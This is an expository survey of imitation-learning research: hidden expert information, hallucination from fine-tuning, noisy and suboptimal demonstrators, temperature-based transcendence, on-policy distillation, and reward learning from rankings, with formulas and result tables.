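Hiding inputs can't help if they never contained the information the demonstrator used. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which, so every demonstration ends with a prize. The learner doesn't know, so it picks a box at random. In the demonstrations, the chosen box always held the prize, so after picking, the learner's model predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

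Let $\theta$ be what the expert knew, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. The correct inference about $\theta$ depends on who acted:

$$\text{The expert acted: } P(\theta \mid a, o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$\text{The learner acted: } P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action chosen without knowing $\theta$. The first formula includes the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$ because an expert's choice is evidence about what the expert knew. The learner's own choices are not evidence about $\theta$, but a cloned policy still applies the first formula to them because an expert took every action in its training data.

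The error can outweigh direct evidence. Suppose a slot machine has five arms. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each other arm 10% of the time. The learner tries arm 3 and wins nothing, which should make arm 3 three times less likely to be the best, relative to any other arm. But the learner also treats its own pull as the expert's, which makes arm 3 six times more likely. The probability it gives to arm 3 being the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to 8%, and every further losing pull of arm 3 doubles the odds again. The learner got stuck on a wrong arm in two of three sample runs of this kind, but ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs that used the second formula.

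Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar five-armed problem over 2,000 steps. A slight change in the expert's error rate or the feedback noise could determine whether the cloned policy matched the expert or repeated its first random choice forever. Cloning worked over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes. This fits the arithmetic, since an unreliable expert's choices are weaker evidence.

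Imitation methods that train on the learner's own trajectories matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. These methods include DAgger and, if the learner can practice in the environment, inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated running task, only the expert knew the target speed, and the learner received feedback on whether it was running too fast or too slow. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made behavior cloning perform worse but did not sharply reduce DAgger's performance.

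More recordings of the expert don't remove this bias, no matter how flexible the model is. The learner needs examples of someone guessing wrong and then correcting the guess, which an expert who knows the answer doesn't produce. DAgger provides them by having the expert label situations that follow the learner's own guesses.

Even then, the history must eventually reveal what the expert knew, and early mistakes must be tolerable. In the two-box problem the learner chooses only once, so no method can be right more than half the time. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) adds that a history can contain both clues to what the expert saw and misleading traces of noise, so the learner has to use the clues and ignore the noise.

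Language models have the same problem. Suppose a Reddit poster's summary mentions a sister who doesn't appear in the post. A model trained on such summaries may also mention a sister, then continue as if someone who knew the family had written those words. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the context already makes the hidden information clear, and a lot when the context is ambiguous.

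### Answers built on facts the model lacks

Demonstrators can also know facts that a model did not learn in pretraining. A common conjecture is that fine-tuning on their answers teaches the model to assert things it doesn't know.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions. They sampled 170 answers per question from a Google model and counted a fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, its accuracy on other questions fell, roughly following

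$$\text{accuracy (\%)} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model had fitted. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, because by then the model had fitted few of the unknown facts.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also helped. When half the training examples were unknown and training was stopped early, the model answered 22% of test questions wrongly, down from 57%. Its correct answers also fell, from 43% to 36%, because it declined some questions it could have answered.

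Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect on smaller open models but dispute the usual explanation, that the harm comes from learning to assert unknown things. In their main experiment, accuracy on known facts left out of training fell from 93% to 78% as the model learned new ones. They then taught models the countries of invented places, some with realistic names, such as Bergadena, and others with random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both kinds were equally unknown, so under the usual explanation both should have caused harm. With a million new facts, realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while codes lowered it by at most 4. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite similar old ones. Penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities reduced the original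 15-point drop in accuracy to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts.

This is good evidence about forgetting, but the conjecture also covers questions the model could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that models' answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers they were trained to give on unfamiliar examples.

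Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Stick to What You Know*, using crowd-written answers. They split each answer into separate claims, quizzed the base model on each claim in several ways, and rewrote the answer without the claims the model couldn't recall. If too little was left, they replaced the answer with a refusal. Asked for biographies of 500 people, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the original answers refused 4 times, and 36% of its claims were correct. When trained on the rewritten answers instead, it refused 252 times, and 56% of its claims were correct. By these figures, false claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, and correct ones from about 5,100 to 2,600.

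In a further test, every training set had the same 302 refusals, but the claims in the other answers varied. The model refused to write 214 biographies when it already knew all the claims in those answers, 13 when it knew half, and 4 when it knew none. This suggests that models learn from demonstrations whether to answer when they don't know, in addition to any forgetting. However, the answers also differed somewhat in length, and the test covered only one model.

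### Experts that the learner cannot represent

Missing information is one form of misspecification, in which no policy available to the learner reproduces the expert. A model that is too small for the task is another. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask how close behavior cloning then comes to the best policy available. They measure closeness with the squared Hellinger distance $D^2$ between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole trajectories. For some problems,

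$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi} D^2(\pi, \pi^*) \le \epsilon^2 \quad\text{but}\quad D^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \ge c\,\min(1, \epsilon^2 H)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy and $c$ is a constant. If the best available policy is at a squared distance of 0.001, the cloned one may be at about 0.05 for answers of 50 tokens and 0.5 for answers of 500, leaving out the constant. The horizon, which drops out of the guarantee for realizable experts, is back, and more data don't remove it.

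Part of the reason is that the log loss heavily penalizes a policy that gives almost no probability to a few demonstrated answers, even if the policy is otherwise excellent. A policy that is slightly wrong at every token can have a lower loss, but those small errors add up over a long answer.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the demonstrations contain enough information for a learner to come within a constant factor of the best policy, but the known method takes too much computation to be practical. A modified log loss limits the factor to roughly $H$, and no loss that adds up errors step by step can guarantee much better. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can avoid the growth with $H$ entirely, even for a simple class of sequence models.

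This limit also applies to the step-by-step losses used in online imitation. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention misspecification as a suggested reason why on-policy methods often beat cloning in practice. These methods clearly help in the hidden-context tasks, where later observations reveal what the expert knew, but they do not solve the problem in general.

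### Whether reinforcement learning escapes

Reinforcement learning tests a policy's assumptions by having the policy act on them. A driver that brakes only when the light is on will crash in training and lose reward. A policy that opens boxes at random will find a frog half the time. It still won't know where the prize is, but it can learn to act sensibly anyway, for example by looking for clues first if the task allows it.

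Suppose a correct answer to a factual question earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for $c=1$ and 75% for $c=3$. If wrong answers lose nothing, any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Because reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, it can fit the choice between answering and saying "I don't know" to the model's knowledge, which a demonstrator can't see. This works only if raters notice false claims.

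Becker and colleagues compared public versions of the OLMo 3 model from successive stages of training. The model refused to write 9 of the 500 biographies after supervised fine-tuning, 200 after preference optimization, and 229 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The share of correct claims rose from 31% to 46% and then 52%, but it barely changed on a broader set of topics. The final stage used automatically checked rewards instead of human judgments, so its results are only weak evidence about RLHF.

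In RLHF, the reward model can itself learn the wrong cue. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The comparisons came from a known true reward, so they could check the results against it.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
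|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so "further back" and "closer to the mouth" usually meant the same thing. The reward model learned to reward "further back", and gave its highest scores to a robot that moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the reward model learned a slight association between fast joint movement and success, and the robot learned to spin. These policies scored higher on the learned reward than policies that did the tasks properly, so the failures weren't due to poor optimization.

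Hidden information can also make reward learning fail. When Tien and colleagues removed the food from the feeding robot's observations, training on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, but with a learned reward, success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but dropped the food on the way. It could do the task without observing the food, but the reward model couldn't learn that spilling was bad without the food in its input.

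One possible remedy, similar to DAgger, is to collect new comparisons on the policy's own behavior during training, so that the data include examples of spoons behind heads. This could correct a misread cue, but Tien and colleagues leave open how to learn a reward from judgments that depend on something the reward model can't observe.

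## Random errors in demonstrations

A demonstrator who has all the relevant information can still slip. A driver jerks the wheel, or someone summarizing a post types the wrong word. Sriraman and colleagues model this with a noisy expert, who usually takes the intended action but at each step, with probability $\eta$, takes one from a noise distribution $\nu$ instead:

$$\pi^*_\eta(a \mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a \mid s)$$

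Here $\pi^*$ is the clean expert, meaning what the person intended to do. The learner only ever sees the behavior of $\pi^*_\eta$.

Copying the noisy behavior is easier than recovering the expert's error-free policy. Foster and colleagues' horizon-free guarantee covers copying, as long as the learner can represent the noisy policy. But an exact copy of a driver who slips at 5% of steps also slips at 5% of steps, so only about one in 169 of its 100-step drives contains no slip ($0.95^{100} \approx 1/169$). A learner that recovered the error-free policy would drive better than the person who gave the demonstrations.

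### Imitation as a vote

Suppose a person picks at random among five options half the time and otherwise picks the best one. The best option then comes up 60% of the time (50% on purpose and 10% by luck), and each of the others comes up 10% of the time. A clone with enough data learns these probabilities. If it samples from them, it is wrong 40% of the time, as often as the person, but it is never wrong if it always takes the most probable action.

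A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, interpolates between the two:

$$\pi_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the policy unchanged, and lower temperatures favor the actions that were already likely. In the example, the best option's probability rises from 60% to 90% at $\tau = 0.5$ and to 99.7% at $\tau = 0.25$. At temperatures near zero, the policy almost always takes its most probable action, which practitioners call greedy decoding.

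*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model outperforming all its demonstrators despite being trained only to imitate them. If every demonstrator is equally likely to have supplied any given example, a model that fits their choices learns the average of their policies. At temperature 1, its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. Lowering the temperature shifts the model toward the choices the demonstrators favored most, as in a vote.

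The right move can win the vote without a majority. If one of ten chess players knows the right move in a position and the other nine guess among 20 moves, the right move gets 14.5% of the choices and every other move gets 4.5%. If a different player knows the answer in each of ten equally common kinds of position, then each player is right 14.5% of the time, but the vote is always right.

### The chess experiment

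To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from Lichess, an online chess server. The full collection held about a billion games played between January and October 2023. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, and two others had caps of 1300 and 1500. The models received each game as a string of characters, without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The team rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game.

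At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform those players.

Most of the improvement seems to come from a small number of positions. In games played by the 1000 model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's top move 30% of the time instead of 23%. These results fit the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different places.

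Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model gained less because its data were less varied. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied most among players under 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player with added noise, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. This explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence, and a small network that isn't given the board position may instead have reached its limit.

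The effect removes errors, but Zhang and colleagues say they have no evidence that it produces solutions a human expert could not have found.

### When errors cancel

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) states that this kind of vote works when the demonstrators all face the same distribution of situations, their errors are uncorrelated, and the test situations also occur in the training data.

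One experiment used a web of invented facts, such as who lives in which made-up country. Each simulated expert knew a random 20% of the facts and held an independently drawn false belief about each of the rest. A small language model trained on the writing of 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%.

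When demonstrators' errors are correlated, lowering a clone's temperature can make it less accurate instead of more. If 60% of demonstrators share one misconception and the other 40% answer correctly, a clone sampled at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time, while a greedy clone, which always picks the most likely answer, is never right. Abreu and colleagues note that nonexperts often share misconceptions, so real errors are usually correlated.

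A model can still do better than its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers, for example, comment on law more often than other people do, so their comments outweigh everyone else's. In another experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, but was more likely to write about the areas it knew well. When there were enough experts and this tendency was strong enough, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

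Questions outside the training data are much harder. When an answer required combining two facts, and no single expert knew both, a larger model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on word statistics. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%.

### An exponential number of demonstrations

Sriraman and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about noise. They assume that the learner knows both the noise level and the noise distribution. For each candidate policy, it can then add the noise, check how well the result predicts the demonstrations, and keep the clean version of the best candidate. With $n$ demonstrations, the squared Hellinger distance between the learner and the clean expert is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

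$$\frac{1+\eta\kappa}{(1-\eta)^{H+2}}\cdot\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The number $\kappa$ measures how much the noise favors actions that the clean policies rarely take, and it equals 1 if those policies are deterministic. Without noise the first fraction is 1, which gives the horizon-free rate. With noise, the fraction gives the factor by which the number of demonstrations has to grow for the same guarantee. For deterministic policies it is:

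| Steps in the task | 1% noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 197 |
| 200 | 7.7 | 33,000 |

Noise in demonstrations does little harm as long as a typical trajectory contains less than about one error. Beyond that, the harm grows exponentially with the horizon.

No method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can avoid this in the worst case. The proof uses a chain of situations in which the right action leads to the next link and any wrong action leads to a dead end. Two candidate experts behave identically except at the last link, so a learner can distinguish them only from demonstrations that reach it. With 5% noise, about one in 160 demonstrations reaches the last link of a 100-step chain, and about one in 27,000 reaches the last link of a 200-step chain.

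### Why the vote works in chess

The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what happens after an error. The theory behind the chess experiment assumes unlimited data and a fixed distribution of situations that covers everything in the test, so an error makes one label wrong without changing which situations appear next. On the chain, errors determine which situations appear in the data at all.

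A vote would also work at the last link if enough demonstrations reached it, but too few do. In the simplest version of the construction, with 5% noise, the noisy expert takes the right action at that link 97.5% of the time.

Random errors do less damage in chess than in the chain. A player who blunders usually goes on choosing sensible moves, so the rest of the game remains useful as training data. Written work can be more like the chain. If someone makes an arithmetic error in the third line of a calculation, every later line may follow from the wrong number, and the recording then doesn't show how to continue from the right one.

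### Asking the noisy expert about the learner's situations

On-policy distillation avoids the dead ends by having the learner produce the situations and the expert comment on them. For a language model it goes like this:

1. The learner receives a prompt and writes an answer.
2. At each token, the expert looks at the text the learner has written so far. It either supplies the next token it would write (a label) or gives the probability it would have assigned to a token the learner chose (a score).
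3. The learner trains on these responses. With labels, it learns to predict the expert's tokens, which corresponds to the forward KL. With scores, it raises the probability of tokens that the expert considers more likely than the learner does and lowers the probability of the rest, which corresponds to the reverse KL.
4. The updated learner writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For example, if the learner gives a token a probability of 50% and the expert would give it 5%, the score is $\log(0.05/0.5) = -2.3$, and training makes the token less likely.

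On-policy distillation is a form of online imitation closely related to DAgger, in which the expert labels situations the learner reaches instead of those the expert reaches. Its score measures only agreement with the expert, not the quality of the answer. On the chain, a learner that has worked out the first 99 steps reaches the last link every time, so a few labels there are enough to identify the right expert.

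Sriraman and colleagues prove that an algorithm of this type, which they call NAIL, reaches an expected squared Hellinger distance of at most a constant times

$$\frac{H}{1-\eta}\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}}$$

after $n$ rounds. Doubling the horizon from 100 to 200 steps therefore requires four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. With recorded demonstrations and 5% noise, it requires 169 times as many. NAIL keeps a weight for every candidate policy, which is impractical for a neural network, so the experiments replace this with ordinary gradient training.

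If the clean expert is deterministic, a variant of the algorithm has a bound that no longer depends on the horizon. This variant doesn't need to know the exact noise level or distribution. It needs only limits on both that ensure the right action is more common among the expert's labels than any single wrong action, which is also the condition a vote needs.

### Two tests of on-policy distillation

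In the cleaner test, a small transformer had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. The expert was a network that did this almost perfectly. To make it noisy, the team replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and once a total was wrong, everything the expert wrote after it was random. About 0.3% of demonstrations were free of error, and on average a demonstration had nearly five correct totals before the first wrong one.

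Behavior cloning learned fastest from the clean expert but failed to learn the task from the noisy one, even after more than a million demonstrations. Both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy with the noisy expert.

More surprisingly, standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy expert. It samples the learner's answers at temperature 1, while NAIL generates them greedily. Sampling adds the learner's own random errors, and in this task the expert's responses are useless after any error, whoever made it. A little randomness didn't harm NAIL, but higher temperatures made it worse too. So training on the learner's own situations isn't always enough, because the expert must also be able to help in them.

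A small amount of noise helped behavior cloning in some versions of the task with shorter sums or less noise. Sriraman and colleagues compare this to adding noise on purpose so that demonstrations include unfamiliar situations.

The other test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The expert was a language model with a billion parameters, and the learner was a model from the same family with 270 million. At temperature 1, the expert solved 59.9% of the problems. At temperature 4, the noisy condition, it solved none and often produced random characters.

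The learner started at 9.1%. With the clean expert, the best online methods reached about 40%, well ahead of cloning. With the noisy expert, cloning and standard on-policy distillation failed, but NAIL with scores improved on the learner's starting accuracy. (The paper's main text and appendix disagree on whether NAIL with labels did so as well.)

This result is probably weak evidence about people who make random errors. Raising a model's temperature flattens its probabilities but keeps them in the same order, so the expert model's probabilities still showed how it ranked the tokens. A human expert can't report such probabilities and would have to supply labels instead.

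### How much the expert's labels matter

The theory attributes the gain to the expert's answers in the learner's situations. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, give a reason to doubt this. They trained a student language model with 1.7 billion parameters on math problems, using scores from larger teacher models. They then checked whether the scores on the final answers made right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. With the smallest of three teachers, 30.6% of the scores did the opposite. With the largest, 50.6% did, because that teacher gave low scores to almost everything the student wrote, right or wrong.

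The student improved about equally on competition problems whether it trained on all of its answers, only those with misleading scores, or only those without them. Without a teacher, a fixed penalty on the 20% of tokens that the student had considered least likely worked as well as distillation. When the penalty was larger where the student was less certain, accuracy reached 50%, compared with 35% for distillation.

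Pushing down unlikely tokens is similar to lowering the temperature, so some of the benefit of on-policy distillation may come from the student more often choosing the options it already favored. This can't explain the arithmetic experiment, where the learner had to learn the rule for addition from the expert. It is a more serious concern for models that already had most of the necessary abilities before distillation, as Ding and Zhang's student may have.

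Researchers also disagree about which form the expert's response should take. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* favors training on the expert's own choices, and shows that earlier methods based on the reverse KL don't guarantee steady improvement even when the expert earns a higher reward. In the noisy arithmetic task, however, learning was slightly faster with mixtures of the two objectives than with either alone.

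Having human experts label every token would be very expensive. For software tasks, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) use a cheaper method in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*. The student starts the task and an expert takes over partway through, so the demonstration begins in a situation the student produced.

### Human errors

The noisy-expert model treats each error as independent of earlier ones. Some human errors, such as typing mistakes, are like this. Sriraman and colleagues call their model idealized, and it can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

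The worst case is too pessimistic when people notice their mistakes. A driver who drifts toward the edge of the road and steers back has demonstrated how to recover, which is useful to a learner. The worst case occurs only when errors go uncorrected and make the rest of the demonstration worthless.

Treating errors as independent is too optimistic when they persist or repeat. A tired driver, for example, may react slowly for an hour. Errors that last for many steps affect both later situations and later actions, so a clone can learn a connection between the two that the driver never intended, much like the policy that brakes because the brake light is on. Errors also tend to be most frequent in difficult situations, where the right action may no longer be the most common one.

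Without some assumption about the noise, the expert's error-free behavior isn't well defined. If 30% of posters leave their question out of the summary, the data can't show whether they forgot it or thought it unnecessary. A learner that treats the omission as noise will always include the question, which is an improvement only if they forgot.

Online labeling helps with errors that vary from one occasion to the next, because the learner can collect several labels for similar situations and follow the most common one. It doesn't correct errors that come from a false belief, because someone who believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9 will give the same wrong label every time.

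## Demonstrations that are consistently worse than the goal

Taking a vote among demonstrators removes errors that vary between demonstrations, but not an error that most demonstrators share. Suppose several people steer a robot arm by remote control to put a nut on a peg, and the camera angle makes all of them aim 5 millimeters too far left. Each attempt also misses by a random amount of about 10 millimeters. Averaging 100 demonstrations shrinks the random error to about 1 millimeter but leaves the 5-millimeter error unchanged, so further demonstrations only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong position.

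The shortfall of a cloned policy $\hat\pi$ from the best possible one has two parts:

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi_{\text{demo}})}_{\text{the demonstrators' shortfall}} \;+\; \underbrace{J(\pi_{\text{demo}}) - J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{imitation error}}$$

More data and better training reduce the second part but not the first, which limits how well a faithful imitator can perform.

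### Copying common falsehoods

Pretraining a language model is a form of cloning, because the model learns to predict what people wrote. In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Lin, Hilton and Evans tested whether models also pick up what people commonly get wrong. They wrote 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, for example about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, which makes sense if a better predictor of human text also predicts human falsehoods better. (The team had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, so the scores exaggerate how often such models repeated falsehoods in general.)

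That trend no longer holds. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their RLHF models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the pretrained model was only slightly better on this test than GPT-3.5, and that RLHF then improved it greatly. The pretraining data presumably contained the correct answers as well, and the raters' judgments changed which answers the model gave. This only works if the raters don't hold the misconception themselves.

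### Robots trained by operators of mixed skill

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the skill of human operators matters. For its benchmark, robomimic, six people remotely controlled simulated robot arms, and each gave 50 demonstrations per task. Two of them were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced. In the Can task, the robot moves a can from one bin to another, and in the Square task, it fits a square nut onto a rod.

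The team also tried two offline reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn from a fixed set of recordings and their rewards without making new attempts. The reward was one point for completing the task. BCQ stays close to the recorded actions, while CQL lowers its value estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Cloning with memory | BCQ | CQL |
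|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, two worst operators | 57 | 92 | 29 | 4 |
| Can, two best operators | 83 | 99 | 62 | 21 |
| Square, two worst operators | 22 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Square, two best operators | 59 | 66 | 32 | 1 |
| Square, both pairs together | 47 | 73 | 15 | 1 |

Plain cloning on Square succeeded more than twice as often with demonstrations from good operators as with the same number from worse ones. Adding the worst operators' recordings to the best operators' lowered plain cloning's success rate from 59% to 47%. The same addition helped a version that uses a recurrent network to take the recent past into account, possibly because the network can tell from the recent past which operator's style the robot has been following and continue in that style instead of mixing several.

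All these figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which the team found by running the robot 50 times at each one. They also don't measure speed. The weaker operators took longer to finish, and a clone that copies their slowness still counts as a success.

Offline reinforcement learning did well on recordings from partly trained robot policies, where BCQ lifted a cube 91% of the time, compared with 65% for cloning. On the human recordings, neither BCQ nor CQL ever beat plain cloning. Their most surprising failure was on a dataset that paired a successful and a failed human attempt from each starting position. Offline reinforcement learning can use the reward to tell the two attempts apart, while cloning copies both, yet cloning succeeded 64% of the time, BCQ 45% and CQL 6%.

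### When learning from rewards should win

These results conflict with a good theoretical case for using rewards. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, analyze an algorithm that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action, meaning the total reward that follows it. Leaving out discounting, the algorithm repeats this update:

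$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; \hat r(s,a) - b(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ are the rewards and transitions estimated from the recordings. The penalty $b$ is large for actions that appear rarely and shrinks as examples accumulate, so the learner doesn't favor an action just because it happened to turn out well once. The maximum lets the learner combine the best parts of different recordings. If one operator grasps well but inserts badly, and another does the reverse, it can learn grasping from the first and insertion from the second.

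This requires a reward for each recorded step, which ordinary demonstrations don't include. For many tasks, though, someone only needs to mark whether each attempt succeeded.

To compare the two methods, let $C^*$ be the largest factor by which the best policy favors any situation and action compared with the recordings. Recordings of the best policy itself have $C^* = 1$. If a trajectory earns at most one point in total, there are $|S|$ possible situations and the data contain $N$ steps, then the shortfalls are at most

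$$\text{Cloning: } \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N} \qquad\quad \text{Rewards: } \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N}$$

with constants and logarithms left out. The first term for cloning is the demonstrators' shortfall again, and it doesn't depend on $N$. With 100 situations and a horizon of 100, the bounds are:

| Recordings | Steps recorded | Cloning | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless ($C^* = 1$) | 1 million | 0.01 | 0.11 |
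| Flawless ($C^* = 1$) | 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Slightly off ($C^* = 1.01$) | 1 million | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Slightly off ($C^* = 1.01$) | 100 million | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Cloning has the better guarantee when the demonstrations are flawless, but a small flaw is enough to make its guarantee the worse one. These guarantees are worst-case bounds, so a clone of a slightly flawed demonstrator won't normally lose half its points.

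Rewards can also help with near-expert data if the task is long and only a few situations require the expert's exact choice. A driver crossing an empty parking lot can take almost any path but must steer accurately through the exit. The cloning loss weights every steering movement equally, whereas the rewards can be used to identify which ones matter. Kumar and colleagues show that, for long tasks, learning with rewards from sufficiently noisy recordings can beat cloning an expert. Their experiments with mazes, robots and Atari games support this when the algorithms are carefully tuned.

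Robomimic seems to meet several of these conditions. Operators of different skill made the recordings, and the reward is a single point for success. The tasks are also fairly long. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026) reports an average of 194 steps for the mixed-skill recordings of three of them. But the theory concerns a finite list of situations and a penalty of the right size, while BCQ and CQL must use neural networks to estimate values for continuous movements. A shortage of failures in the human data can't be the whole explanation, because both algorithms also lost on the set with paired failures.

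Newer algorithms have narrowed the gap. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on eight simulated control tasks. CQL again did far worse than cloning on all of them. EDP, an offline method that uses a diffusion policy, beat a cloned diffusion policy on five, mostly by a few points. But on a task where a robotic hand moves a ball, it succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 67% for cloning. The rewards came from hand-written rules, so the tests don't show how well EDP would do with rewards from people.

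### Ranking poor demonstrations

Ranking demonstrations requires less information than specifying a reward at every step. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo et al., 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that uses such a ranking to outperform the demonstrators. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrations are close to optimal, so it tends to reproduce their flaws. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. If laps of 60, 50 and 40 seconds are ranked from worst to best, a reward for speed explains the ranking and also implies that a 30-second lap would be better than any of them.

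T-REX works as follows:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best. Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs.
2. The developers cut short clips from the demonstrations and train a reward network to give the clip from the better one a higher total. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss used for reward models in RLHF.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm practices in the environment and trains a new policy to score well on the learned reward. Nobody supplies any more labels.

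*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which doesn't need a human ranking. D-REX clones the demonstrator and runs the clone with different amounts of random noise. In the Atari tests, the clone acted at random 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time. D-REX then ranks the runs from least to most noise, on the assumption that less noise means better play, and passes this ranking to T-REX.

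| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

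T-REX beat its best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. However, the demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs, and those given to T-REX were ranked by their true game scores.

The results with people were more mixed. When T-REX learned from demonstrations by human novices, still ranked by true score, it beat the best novice in three of five games. It scored 551 in Ms. Pac-Man, where the best novice had 1,360, and zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Separately, crowdworkers watched videos of the programs' demonstrations and ranked them. Their majority choices agreed with the true scores 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. It failed completely in Enduro, where the rankings were least accurate.

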